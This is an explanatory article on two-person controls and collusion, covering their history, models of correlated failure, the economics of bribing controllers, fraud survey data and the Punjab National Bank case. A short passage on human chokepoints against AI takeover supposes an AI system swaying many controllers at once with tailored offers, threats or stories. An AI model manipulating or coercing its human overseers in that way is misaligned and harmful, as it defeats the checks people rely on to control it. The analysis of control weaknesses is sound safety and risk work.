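# Collusion and correlated compromise in two-person controls

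## What is a two-person control, and what does it assume?

A two-person control is a rule that allows a dangerous or valuable act only if at least two people take part in it or approve it. Banks use such rules for vaults and payments, armed forces for nuclear weapons, and ordinary offices for their accounts. Different fields call the rule dual control, the four-eyes principle, the two-man rule or separation of duties, but the basic requirement is much the same. The people who must take part or approve are called the controllers.

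Official definitions stay close to that condition. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* aims to ensure that "no lone individual has unrestricted access" to a nuclear explosive. The US Air Force rule, quoted in The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, is meant to stop a lone individual from carrying out a wrong or unauthorized procedure on a weapon. Neither definition covers two people acting together, or an outsider who compromises both.

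### The main forms

The best-known form of two-person control is a pair of keys. In American missile silos, as *The President and the Bomb* describes, a launch takes two keys, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. A safe-deposit box works on the same principle, with one key for the bank and one for the customer. Two keys stop a lone thief or saboteur, but they protect less against mistakes, since two people can both turn their keys on a bad order. The nuclear rule therefore also requires each person to know the task well enough to notice when the other does something incorrect or unauthorized, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons.

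Requiring a second person also gives that person access. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. Canada and the United States soon required two people on the flight deck at all times. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reports that many European pilots objected. Their association argued that the stand-in for an absent pilot might be a crew member who could not fly and had passed a weaker background check.

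Bank payments usually go through a maker and a checker. The maker enters the payment, and the checker compares it with the invoice and releases it. If a clerk types £48,000 where the invoice has £4,800, a checker who looks at both will send the payment back. The checker will also catch a clerk who has entered a private account number. This form guards against error at least as much as theft. In a stricter variant, the second person redoes the work from scratch. Pedersen describes a system by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh in which a change to a computer takes effect only if two administrators each make it separately. When the researchers asked test users to plant a hidden way into the system, every user chose a different method or place, so no two changes matched and the system caught them all. Two administrators who had agreed beforehand to make the same change would have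 succeeded.

Separation of duties divides the steps of one process among several people. The University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties (SOD)* lists the three that should be kept apart: custody of the assets, authorization of transactions, and recording. In UCLA's *Segregation of Duties (Preventive & Detective)*, the person who opens the mail and lists the cheques should not also deposit them or keep the accounts of what customers owe. Someone in that office can still pocket a cheque but can't hide the theft, because the list and the accounts are in other hands. To guard against invented suppliers, New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office says in *Segregation of duties* that an employee who can create a supplier's record should not also be able to process its invoices.

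Dividing the steps means that a thief who wants to stay hidden needs collusion, a spoken or tacit agreement between controllers to defeat the control. UCLA adds that the practice fights fraud by discouraging collusion. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the design, because it depends on whether needing a partner deters the people involved.

When there are more than two controllers, a rule can require only some of them to agree. A charity whose bank releases money on the signatures of any two of its five trustees has a 2-of-5 rule. A k-of-n rule has n controllers and a quorum of k, the number whose agreement is enough. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to apply this kind of rule to a secret, such as the key to an encrypted file. His method splits the secret into n shares so that any k of them rebuild it, while k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. Pedersen reports that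 ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, protects a recovery key for that system in this way. It chose trusted representatives from around the world to hold the shares, and at least five of them must bring their shares to recover the key. The advantage of a quorum smaller than the whole group is that one lost smartcard or one death does not lock everybody out.

### Where the rules came from

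In politics, the idea dates back at least to the early Roman Republic, which elected two chief magistrates so that each would restrain the other. The earliest clear case Pedersen found of its use to protect property is a failure from 1855. A British railway company was carrying £12,000 in gold coin from London towards Paris in safes with two locks each. It kept the keys at the two ends of the rail journey, in London and Folkestone, so that nobody on the train could open a safe. A career criminal, Edward Ager, got a wax impression of one key from a railway employee and took an impression of the other himself after finding it in a cupboard left unlocked. The locks worked as intended, but Ager could open them because he had copied both keys.

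Banks then turned the practice into a standard, mostly because they feared lawsuits. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended that two people be present whenever a vault was opened or closed, and that one employee confirm the hour another had set on the time lock. By 1914 a safe-deposit company could tell the US Supreme Court, as a matter of routine, that its boxes opened only when the customer and the company acted together. The accounting version later spread into computing, where Pedersen traces the research back to work by Clark and Wilson in 1987. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, renewed companies' interest in the accounting version.

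The written evidence is thinner for nuclear weapons. Fred Iklé, then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, later recalled that until 1957 the weapons had no safety locks and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to one. By his own account, reprinted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), his study recommended coded locks and two people at all critical controls, and General Curtis LeMay ordered every recommendation carried out. The memorandum dates from October 1958, and its archival entry, *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"* (Wellerstein and Kelly, 2018), mentions the locks and some sensors but not the second person.

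The earliest official nuclear document that Pedersen found is a June 1962 memorandum by President Kennedy. Attached to it is a paper by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, on permissive action links, the coded locks that keep a weapon from arming. Wiesner wanted the locks to guard against "an individual psychotic", but also against unauthorized use by American or allied forces and seizure by an organized group. The people who built these safeguards therefore did consider groups, and relied on hardware to stop them. A 1973 Sandia report describes how the locks were combined with two-person control. When a crew reset a lock, one person entered half of the code and another person entered the other half. Nobody has documented how the practice spread from banks to missiles, if it did. Pedersen suggests, only as a theory, that other industries copied the banks.

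### The assumption of independence

All of these forms rest on independence, the condition that one controller's failure does not change the probability that another fails. Let each controller fail on a given occasion with probability p, whether through carelessness, dishonesty or fear. If the two are independent, both fail with probability

p × p = p².

If controllers fail independently, each with a probability p of, say, one in a hundred, the pair fails one time in ten thousand. Requiring a third controller lowers that to one in a million, at the cost of one more salary.

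Quorums lose some of the security gained by requiring two people. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the third controller protects against a lost key but also gives an attacker another person to target. The attacker needs any two of the three controllers, and there are three possible pairs, so the probability that at least two fail is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. When p is one in a hundred, that is about three in ten thousand, three times the risk of a plain pair.

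Squaring the failure rate is valid only if the two controllers fail independently. Elise Rowan's chapter on nuclear risk in *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015) explains that the probabilities of independent events multiply, but that multiplying those of dependent events may understate the risk. Rowan recounts a 1961 accident in which a B-52 broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of the bombs had four safety switches, and the same crash disabled three of them. Anyone who had multiplied four small probabilities would have thought this nearly impossible. Failures that occur together more often than independence predicts are called correlated failures. In the extreme case, whatever defeats one controller always defeats the other, and the pair fails one time in a hundred, as often as one person would.

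The Department of Defense typically puts two different electronic locks in each warhead, opened by different signals, so that a flaw in one will not carry over to the other. Two-person controls tend to pair similar people instead. Army researchers quoted by Pedersen describe the two-person rule as calling for two people "of equal experience, training and qualification". This makes sense because a novice can't catch an expert's mistake. But the similarity that helps the two check each other also makes them less independent. People with the same training, employer and pay may both believe the same forged message or give in to the same kind of pressure.

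It is also hard to assign a value to p for deliberate attacks. For slips and accidents, p is a frequency that someone could in principle measure, but an adversary chooses the day and the method, and keeps looking for ones that work. According to Rowan, the US National Academies recognized how hard it is to put probabilities on attacks against nuclear weapon sites and advised against relying on this kind of calculation to improve the sites' security.

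### Four ways it breaks

A two-person control can fail without anyone being dishonest if the second person doesn't actually check. The bankers' committee of 1904 complained that attendants were handling both keys to a customer's box, sometimes with the customer out of sight, and attributed this to courtesy on one side and laziness on the other. The modern equivalent is rubber-stamping, where the second person approves something without examining it.

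Collusion is the failure most people think of. The Serious Fraud Office recommends that whoever orders goods not be able to confirm in the accounts that the goods arrived. If the buyer and the person who confirms delivery agree to split the money, the organization pays for goods that never came, even though its records look correct.

Controllers can also fail together without colluding, when one technical or deceptive attack reaches several of them. Two honest checkers who read the same falsified screen will both approve the payment. An attacker can also exploit exceptions to the rule. The 2013 Air Force instruction summarized in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* lets crews depart from the two-person requirement when an emergency immediately threatens people or a weapon. This exception is sensible, but a convincing false emergency would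 suspend the rule for everyone present.

Finally, an outsider can go to each controller separately. Ager did this with wax in 1855. In 1983, six armed men entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow, where two guards held the vault keys and each knew only part of the combination. An employee working with the robbers had told them which two guards to look for. They poured a flammable liquid over both guards, got the vault open and left with three tons of gold. In Belfast in 2004, gangs went to the homes of two Northern Bank officials who had vault keys, threatened their families, made the two men let them into the bank the next evening, and stole £26.5 million. A correlated compromise occurs when one adversary or one cause compromises several controllers in this way, whether or not they know of each other.

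Employers have mostly responded by choosing controllers carefully. Pedersen found a century of demands that controllers be honest and prudent, but no specific practice against extraordinary coercion in the historical documents. A kidnapper can still coerce an honest employee through their family.

### People as a barrier to AI

Some writers on AI safety propose such rules as a defence against takeover, in which an AI system gains lasting control over people who never agreed to it. Such a system would need things done in the physical world, at least at first, and people work at many of the places where those things happen, such as missile silos, power stations, laboratories that handle pathogens, and the data centres where the AI itself runs. These writers want to keep people at these chokepoints and require more than one of them for any drastic step. But an AI system that can hold many conversations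 at once might try to sway every controller in the same hour, with a different offer, threat or story for each.

Two-person controls are also applied unevenly. Pedersen reports that the US advisory board on biosecurity declined, in 2009 and again in 2011, to recommend a mandatory two-person rule for laboratories working with dangerous pathogens, and left the choice to each institution. Many researchers thought the rule was a burden, and a Defense Department task force found that cameras could do better at detection and deterrence. In January 2009, a researcher left Canada's high-security microbiology laboratory with 22 vials of biological material. The laboratory learned of it in May, when American border officers found the vials in the trunk of a car.

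## How much protection remains when the controllers' failures are linked?

A real pair of controllers will usually fall somewhere between independence and the extreme case in which the two always fail together. The correlation, written r, measures where. If each controller fails with probability p, the probability that both fail rises from p² at the first end to p at the other. The most that a link between them can add is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p). The correlation is the share of this maximum that the link actually adds, so

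P(both fail) = p² + r p(1 − p).

Let p be 1% and r be 0.1, which most people would call a weak correlation. Then p² is 0.0001 and the correlation adds 0.00099. The total is 0.00109, or about one in 900, which is about eleven times the figure for independent failures.

Making controllers more careful reduces the risk less when their failures are linked. If better training cuts each person's failure rate, p, from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, an independent pair becomes a hundred times safer. With the correlation, r, still at 0.1, the pair fails about one time in 9,900, which is only eleven times safer than before, because the part of the risk due to the link is roughly proportional to p rather than p². Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the risk at p = 1%, though an office would still expect only one joint failure in about 5,000 decisions.

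The formula is easier to apply to a real pair of controllers when written as a conditional probability. If one controller fails, the probability that the other also fails is r + (1 − r)p. In the example, this is 10.9%, compared with 1% overall. Someone deciding whether a second signature is worth having can ask directly how often the second person gets it wrong when the first does.

Herberger and Boring (2016) point out in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that an error can also make a later success more likely. One person's error might put a colleague on guard, for instance. The gain is small, because at best it removes the one joint failure in ten thousand that an independent pair would have had. When one failure makes another more likely, joint failures can become a hundred times as common.

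### Linked without any contact

Two controllers can fail together without ever communicating if the same change in circumstances affects both. Suppose that on 5% of occasions someone offers both controllers money for their approval, and each decides alone, accepting with probability 20%. Each then fails on 5% × 20% = 1% of occasions, the same rate as before. But both fail on 5% × 20% × 20% = 0.2% of occasions, which is twenty times the rate for independent failures and corresponds to an r of about 0.19.

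The two controllers do not communicate, and their decisions are independent while the offer lasts. Their failures are correlated because both are exposed to the offer on the same 5% of occasions and safe on the other 95%. Adding a third controller in the same position lowers the joint failure rate to one in 2,500, compared with one in a million for three people whose failures were independent.

Software engineers once relied on separate work to prevent such links. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification and the system takes the majority answer, on the assumption that separate teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27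 versions of a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 trial cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of another version already tested on several million cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

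Joint failures varied widely between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of those cases and 613 others, so it was useless as a check on the Virginia program. If the two had failed independently, they would probably not have failed together even once in the million cases. Other pairs were close to independent. One had 15 joint failures, when 11 would be expected under independence.

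About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a line. These faults came from gaps in understanding, and even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson stress that they tested only one application, and that several versions may still be more reliable than one, though by less than independence implies. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the question is current again because language models have made it easy to write extra versions.

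A year before the journal article, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why this should happen. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input, take the share of programmers whose programs would get it wrong, and call that its difficulty. Two programmers picked at random both fail on a given input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives

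P(both fail) = p² + the variance of the difficulty,

where p is the average difficulty. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so only then are the failures independent. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If chance decides between the conditions, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

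The bribery example follows the same formula. The "difficulty" is 20% on one occasion in twenty and zero on the rest, so its variance is 0.0019, and adding p² gives 0.2% again. A rushed Friday or an unusually good forgery would have the same effect if it made the decision harder for both people.

Adding members is an inefficient way to overcome links of this kind. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, programs fail on average two times in ten thousand, and a majority vote needs seventeen of them to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough. It may be easier to find two members with different weak points. Two particular programs can fail on separate sets of inputs, and so never fail together, however often programs by different programmers fail together on average.

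It is hard to confirm that two controllers fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for programs that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming independence. People who control dangerous actions make far fewer decisions than a computer does, so their records contain even less evidence.

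### Estimates from nuclear engineering

Nuclear plants have the same problem with their backup pumps and generators, and their analysts need figures. The simplest tool in the NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures, β, comes from causes that all the components share, and that such a cause always disables every one of them. The remaining failures are independent. For two components,

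P(both fail) = βp + (1 − β)²p².

With β at 10% and p at 1%, the chance that both components fail is about one in 900, close to the result for a correlation of 0.1. Adding a third component hardly helps, because shared causes still make all the components fail one time in a thousand, however many there are.

In practice, a shared cause often disables only some of the components. According to the guide, the beta-factor model gives reasonable results in some cases for up to about three or four components and is generally too pessimistic for more. An alternative is the binomial failure rate model, in which shocks arrive with a certain frequency and give each component the same separate chance of failing. The shared offer fits this model, since the shock comes on 5% of occasions and each controller then fails with probability 20%. The original model tended to underestimate failures in large groups,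 so the guide recommends a version that also includes lethal shocks, which disable every component at once. Similarly, a third controller helps against an offer that each person weighs separately but adds nothing against a forged order that would convince anybody.

The beta factor became the standard choice in many industries because the international safety standard IEC 61508 considers it, according to a literature review by Punnekkat and others. Ma reports in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (2026) that nuclear risk studies have mostly moved on to models that estimate separately how often a shared cause disables two components, three, and so on. They can do this because American regulators have a database of such failures, but no comparable database seems to exist for bank officers or missile crews.

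For human error, analysts use THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, described it in draft, and Sandia National Labs published the final version in 1983. Dependence there means that success or failure at one task changes the probability of failure at another, whether the same person does both tasks or different people do them. An analyst judges how closely two tasks are connected and picks one of five levels. If k is the probability that the second task fails when nothing links it to the first, its probability of failure after a first failure is:

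- k for zero dependence
- (1 + 19k)/20 for low dependence
- (1 + 6k)/7 for moderate dependence
- (1 + k)/2 for high dependence
- 1 for complete dependence

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are cases of one formula, a weighted average of k and 1. When both tasks have the same error rate, it is the formula r + (1 − r)p from above, with the weight in place of the correlation. For an error rate of 1% it gives these values:

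| Dependence | Weight (r) | Second fails after the first has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 0.05 | 5.95% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 0.143 | 15.1% | about 1 in 660 |
| High | 0.5 | 50.5% | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Even "low" dependence makes a joint failure six times as likely as independence does. But the weights are much less certain than they look. The handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them as data came in, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park made a first attempt at estimating them, using students who started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the weights ranged from 0.2 to 1. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students, and the same student performed both actions in a pair. The results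 are a reason to doubt that 0.05 is high enough for closely related tasks, but they can't establish the right weight for two separate controllers.

Replacing one of the people may not be enough to break the link. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a guide to a later method based on THERP, trace dependence to a mistaken picture of the situation, which an organization's culture can pass from one crew to the next. New information breaks the link if it changes that picture. They also write that an operator who misdiagnoses a fault (a mistake) is more likely to err again, but one who understands the situation and presses the wrong button (a slip) is not.

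Multiplying the probabilities of individual errors easily produces tiny numbers, so some nuclear analysts set a minimum value for the probability of joint human error. The rule may have begun as a prompt to look for overlooked dependence between errors, according to Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), although many people have treated it as an absolute limit. Looking for dependence would be just as useful to a bank that gets one in a million by multiplying its controllers' failure probabilities.

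### Buying two signatures

These models treat failure as a matter of chance, but a bribe is only partly that. In the earlier example, a tempting offer arose by chance on 5% of occasions, and both controllers failed together one time in 500. An adversary who wants the pair's approval makes the offer deliberately, so the 5% becomes 100%. Each controller then accepts with probability 20%, and both accept with probability 4%, or one time in 25. Nobody could have learned this higher rate from the same controllers' record in years without such an adversary.

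A controller's reservation price is the smallest offer they would accept for breaking the rule. If the offer is fixed and the controllers' reservation prices are independent, the chance that both accept is still the product of their individual chances. In the example, a third controller would cut the buyer's chance of success from 4% to 0.8%. Adding controllers therefore works well against a buyer who has one sum to offer and cannot try again.

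The result is different if the buyer can raise the offer. Suppose one controller's reservation price is $200,000 and the other's is $500,000. A buyer who knows these prices and has $700,000 can buy both. The more expensive controller adds $500,000 to the bill but does not reduce this buyer's chance of success.

The contrast grows with the number of controllers. Suppose reservation prices are spread evenly between zero and $1 million, and an act needs ten controllers. A buyer who offers each controller a fixed $500,000 would win over any one of them half the time, and all ten about one time in a thousand. A buyer who instead pays each controller their own price spends $5 million on average, the same total as the fixed offers, and succeeds every time. Adding an eleventh controller would halve the first buyer's chance of success but raise the second buyer's average cost by a tenth.

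The second buyer gains by tailoring the offer to each person. If the controllers' prices are $200,000 and $500,000, a uniform offer must be $500,000 each for both to accept. That costs $1,000,000 and overpays the cheaper controller by $300,000. If the buyer has only $700,000 and splits it equally, only one controller accepts the $350,000 offer, and the control holds. In general, a uniform offer costs the highest reservation price times the number of people, while tailored offers cost the sum of the prices. The gap is widest when one person demands much more than the rest. Four controllers at $100,000 and a fifth at $1 million cost $1.4 million with tailored offers and $5 million with a uniform one. Tailored offers can also take forms other than cash, such as a job for a controller's son, which may cost the buyer less than the cash the controller would have demanded.

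The buyer will struggle to find out the prices. The buyer can start low and raise the offer, but a target who sees it rise has a reason to wait for more, and the target may report each approach.

Even if a buyer knows both controllers' prices, the combined bribes can cost enough to protect something of modest value. If the $700,000 pair guards a single payment of $600,000, bribing both would cost more than the theft brings in, although bribing either one would have been profitable if that person had been the only controller. If the same pair guards $50 million, the bribes are a small fraction of the proceeds. Limiting how much two people may release can therefore protect an organization, provided a buyer can't use the same two repeatedly.

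Some people would refuse any bribe, so the chances that each controller can be bought multiply again, even when the buyer has unlimited money. Suppose that 30% of suitable candidates would refuse any sum, and that the buyer needs every controller's approval. One controller stops the buyer 30% of the time. If the employer picks controllers independently, two stop the buyer 51% of the time and three 66%. If the quorum is smaller than the whole group, the buyer can go around someone who refuses. Better selection can help more than adding people. If the employer could raise the share who would refuse any sum to 60%, one controller would stop the buyer 60% of the time, compared with 51% for two controllers before.

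## What do fraud surveys show about collusion?

After a fraud, employers sometimes find out how many people took part, though they rarely learn what it would take to bribe their staff. The largest collection of such cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body whose members investigate frauds that people commit against their own employers. The latest edition of its survey, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with total losses of more than $3.4 billion.

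ACFE ran the survey online from July to September 2025. It asked examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, and accepted only finished investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. It received 10,276 responses and could use fewer than a quarter of them.

About half of the frauds, 49%, involved more than one person, and these cost more:

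| People involved | Share of cases | Lower quartile | Median loss | Upper quartile | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $12,000 | $55,000 | $250,000 | $696,000 |
| Two | 18% | $35,000 | $125,000 | $580,000 | $1,490,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $65,000 | $324,000 | $1,600,000 | $2,798,000 |

Three quarters of the frauds by three or more people cost at least $65,000, which is more than the typical lone fraud. But a quarter of the people who acted alone cost their employer $250,000 or more, so a large fraud doesn't always need an accomplice. A few very large cases pull the means far above the medians, even though ACFE capped the most extreme values before averaging. Multiplying each mean by its number of cases suggests that joint frauds account for about three quarters of all the money lost.

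Part of the gap may reflect the number of people involved. The median loss caused by two people is $125,000, which works out to $62,500 each, only slightly more than the $55,000 for someone working alone. For groups of three or more, the median loss works out to at most $108,000 per person.

The pattern was similar two years earlier. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), based on 1,921 cases, reports a median loss of $75,000 for frauds by one person and $329,000 for those by three or more. Since then, the median for groups has barely changed, while the median for lone frauds has fallen by more than a quarter. The ratio between them rose from 4.4 to 5.9, so it is not a fixed multiplier. The agreement between editions is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on the same kind of respondent and share any resulting bias.

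### Who the partners were

ACFE uses "collusion" for any fraud with more than one perpetrator, which is much broader than an agreement between the two people in a two-person control. For example, a purchasing manager who takes a kickback from a supplier counts as colluding, but may never have had to persuade a colleague to take part.

In ACFE's data, 48% of the partners were other employees, 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. Only the employee group is likely to contain many pairs of controllers. If ACFE counted each joint fraud once, roughly a quarter of all frauds involved a second employee (48% of the 49% that were joint). That is probably still too high an estimate of collusion between controllers, since two warehouse workers can steal stock together without either having to approve what the other does.

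The median loss was $372,000 when the partner was a customer, $240,000 when it was a vendor and $200,000 when it was another employee. Collusion with another employee, which matters most for a two-person control, had the smallest median loss of the three, but it was still more than three times the median for one person acting alone.

Some types of fraud are also more likely than others to involve several people. More than one person took part in 62% of corruption cases and in 52% of cases involving false refunds or voided sales at a till. Most cases of stolen goods and falsified financial statements also involved more than one person. Some forms of corruption require this by definition, since a bribe needs both a payer and a recipient.

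The type of scheme then affects the size of the loss. The median loss was $150,000 for corruption and $100,000 for theft or misuse of the employer's assets. For falsified financial statements it was $1 million, but ACFE measures those losses by the amount the accounts were misstated, which may be far more than anyone took. These cases are only 6% of the total, too few to explain the difference in medians, but they can affect the means considerably.

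### Does collusion cause the larger losses?

ACFE suggests that several people can do more damage partly because they can get around controls more easily together. That is plausible, but the same figures could arise if people who want to steal more have to find partners. Suppose a company requires a second signature on every payment above $10,000. A clerk acting alone will stay below that limit, and anyone who wants $500,000 in one payment will need an accomplice. Investigators would later find small lone frauds and large joint ones, partly because the control had limited how much people could steal alone.

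In this example, collusion makes the large theft possible, but the difference in medians doesn't measure its effect, because the people who looked for a partner were already planning a larger theft. An accomplice would not necessarily have turned the clerk's $5,000 theft into a $500,000 one.

Seniority is another explanation. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $125,000 for managers and about $50,000 for other employees. Senior people can move more money and may find it easier to get subordinates to help. ACFE's statistical table gives losses by position and by number of people, but not by both together.

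The table allows a rough check on how much of the gap seniority could explain. Owners and executives were the perpetrators in 333 of the cases with a known loss, while 631 cases involved three or more people. Suppose that all 333 were among the 631, that managers led the other groups, and that the number of people had no effect of its own. Interpolating between ACFE's quartiles then gives these groups a median loss of about $250,000, which is still less than the actual $324,000. This division is also implausible, because ordinary employees committed about two in five of all the frauds and some of them surely worked in groups. Seniority probably explains part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. Properly separating its effect from those of the type of scheme and the number of people would require comparing individual cases that were alike in the other respects.

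Asking each examiner for their largest case also affects how common collusion appears. Suppose only one fraud in five is collusive, but collusive frauds are always larger than lone ones. An examiner who has handled five cases has a 67% chance of having seen at least one collusive fraud (1 − 0.8⁵), and would report that one. In reality, some lone frauds are larger than some collusive ones, so the distortion must be smaller. But 29% of ACFE's respondents had investigated more than twenty cases in the past two years, so they had many smaller frauds to leave out.

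These cases also exclude frauds that nobody discovered. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the sample, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Each additional participant might talk, which would make joint frauds easier to catch and therefore overrepresented in the data. But two controllers who vouch for each other may be unusually hard to catch. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

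Even the 49% figure depends on which regions the responses came from. The United States and Canada supplied 43% of the cases and were among the regions where joint fraud was least common. Joint fraud was most common in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia, so a larger share of responses from those regions would have raised the overall figure.

### How often does collusion defeat a two-person control?

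ACFE's data cannot show how much a two-person control reduces the risk of fraud, mainly because they cover only organizations where a fraud took place. Suppose that 1,000 offices have a two-person control and that collusion defeats it in ten of them each year. Another 100 have no such control, and lone thieves steal from ten of them each year. Examiners would report ten joint frauds and ten lone ones, close to the even split that ACFE found. But the yearly risk of fraud would be 1% in the offices with the control and 10% in the others.

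The questions do not isolate two-person controls either. The 18 anti-fraud measures that ACFE tracks include hotlines, surprise audits and compulsory holidays, but neither separation of duties nor dual approval. Examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main contributing weakness in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%. Collusion is not among the published answers. Many cases may have had no second controller to corrupt, and in some of the overrides a senior person may have ignored the second controller.

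The survey shows that joint fraud is common among the cases examiners investigate and is associated with larger losses. A bank would be wrong to assume that its employees will never find a partner in fraud. But we can't infer from the 49% figure how likely a given pair of controllers is to collude. Interviews with convicted co-offenders can at least show how partners came to trust each other, and researchers can vary the number of officials in bribery experiments while keeping everything else the same.

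Accounting and auditing standards treat collusion as a limitation that no control design can remove. COSO, a committee of American accounting and auditing bodies, publishes the framework that most large US companies use to assess their internal controls. The framework's 2013 edition lists collusion among the inherent limitations of any internal control system. The US Government Accountability Office's standards for federal agencies, known as the Green Book, advise managers to separate duties so that a senior person cannot override the controls, but warn that this protection is never absolute because people can collude.

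Auditing standards go further because collusion can corrupt the evidence as well as the transaction. Under AS 2401, which covers audits of companies listed in the United States, auditors must recognize that even when they do their work properly, they may find false evidence persuasive if people colluded to produce it. The international standard, ISA 240, also warns that collusion makes fraud harder to detect. None of these standards includes an estimate of how often people collude.

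### The Punjab National Bank fraud

In January 2018 staff at Punjab National Bank (PNB), a large Indian bank majority-owned by the government, discovered that one of its Mumbai branches had been guaranteeing foreign loans without recording them. The loans had gone to companies of the jeweller Nirav Modi, and similar loans had gone to companies of his uncle, Mehul Choksi. The frauds totalled about $2 billion, according to Onmanorama (2018). Most of the details come from prosecutors and from witness statements that no trial court has tested. The trial court had still not framed charges in February 2024, when a judge granted bail to the main accused bank official after almost six years in custody.

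In these guarantees, called letters of undertaking, PNB promised a foreign bank that it would repay a loan to an Indian importer if the importer did not. A PNB manager described the normal procedure in a statement summarized in *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (2022), a Westminster Magistrates' Court ruling on Modi's extradition from Britain. The importer applied with invoices and shipping papers. The head of the branch approved the letter if the importer had a large enough credit limit, and otherwise required a cash deposit of 110% of the amount. The foreign-exchange department then sent the letter over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. At the same time, it recorded the letter in PNB's central ledger and charged a commission.

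The foreign bank released the money because it had received the SWIFT message. PNB's managers relied on the ledger to see what PNB had promised. The two systems were not linked automatically, so someone who sent the message and skipped the ledger entry could commit PNB to a debt without its managers seeing it.

Prosecutors say that Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager in the foreign-exchange department, and Manoj Kharat, a clerk, did this for years. A SWIFT message at the branch passed through a maker, a verifier and an authoriser. The charge sheet quoted in The Hindu's *Choksi firms caused over ₹130-cr. loss in 2017* (2018) describes ten letters for Choksi's companies, issued on one day and worth $28.5 million, for which Kharat was both maker and verifier and Shetty was the authoriser. Because Kharat held two of the three roles, only two people had to collude to complete the message.

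It may have taken even less than that. Shetty told investigators that he obtained a high-level SWIFT password without permission and shared it with people at Modi's companies, they said, according to Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018). If so, the system could have recorded an approval by someone who had never seen the message. A shared password lets one person act as both controllers, and the approval log won't show that this happened.

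The men then had to hide the letters. The bail order, *Gokulnath Raghu Shetty vs Central Bureau Of Investigation And Anr* (Karnik, 2024), describes how Shetty sent SWIFT messages directly, without ledger entries, so that his superiors did not learn of the letters. The paper records also disappeared. An employee of Modi's group told investigators that he brought the application documents to Shetty and, on instructions from his own office, collected the bank's originals four to seven days later.

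The scheme also depended on a steady supply of new letters, because Modi's companies used money raised on them to repay loans raised on old ones. The foreign banks got their money back, so they had no reason to complain. According to the prosecution case set out in *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (Special CBI Court, Greater Mumbai, 2025), Modi's companies obtained 1,214 letters between 2011 and 2017, worth about $3.73 billion in total. Only the last 150, worth about $1 billion, were still unpaid when the fraud came to light.

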